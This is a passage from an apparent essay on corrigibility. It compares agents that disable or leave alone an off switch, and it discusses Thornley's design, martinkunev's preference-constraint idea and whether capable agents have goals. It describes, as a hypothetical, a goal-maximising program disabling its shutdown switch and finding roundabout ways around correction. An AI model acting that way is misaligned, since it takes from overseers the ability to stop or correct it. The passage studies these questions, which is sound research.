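|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Disables the switch | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 (it always plays two) |

A program whose only goal is to win as often as possible disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options at each length and leaves the switch alone because that is better at both lengths. It can still try hard to win, and a longer search would still help it.

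If designs like these work, an agent can be both goal-directed and corrigible. But they are proposals, and an agent that accepts shutdown might still not accept a new goal. Self-improvement could also make an agent harder to correct, even if it never opposes correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes that raise an agent's expected utility can damage its ability to learn later, so that a limited amount of feedback no longer corrects it properly.

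martinkunev suggests another approach in *Understanding agent preferences*, the original LessWrong post, which is to define corrigibility as a set of constraints on preferences. If preferences are patterns of choice, a designer could require that the agent never choose to disable its off switch when another option is available, without having to decide what its goal is. But the constraint would have to cover options the agent has not yet found. A program that leaves the switch alone after a short search might discover a roundabout way to disable it after a long one, just as it discovered the attack on its king.

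### Whether to build a goal and whether there is one

martinkunev's reason for doubting the goal-based view concerns what kind of agent people should build. The reader's question about the chess player concerned an agent that already existed. If goal-directed agents resist correction, this is a good reason to avoid building them, but it gives no evidence that a particular agent has no goal. The danger of a gas leak does not make it less likely that a house has one.

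The reply on LessWrong says that people who want corrigible systems should question goal-directedness, which is sensible advice for anyone who has assumed that every capable agent must have a goal. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* separates two reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals, that intelligence by itself implies a goal and that people are likely to build systems with goals. It disputes only the first. If the post is right, we can't infer from an agent's strength alone that it has a goal, and we have to look at how it was built or what it does.

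Design choices can therefore affect the answer indirectly. If designers take martinkunev's advice, fewer agents will have goals, and knowing that they built a system will be some evidence that it has none. But in the running example, the program's search uses a score for a win to choose moves. Calling the program's preferences a description of its behaviour would not remove that score, or make a version that could foresee the programmer's edit more likely to accept it.
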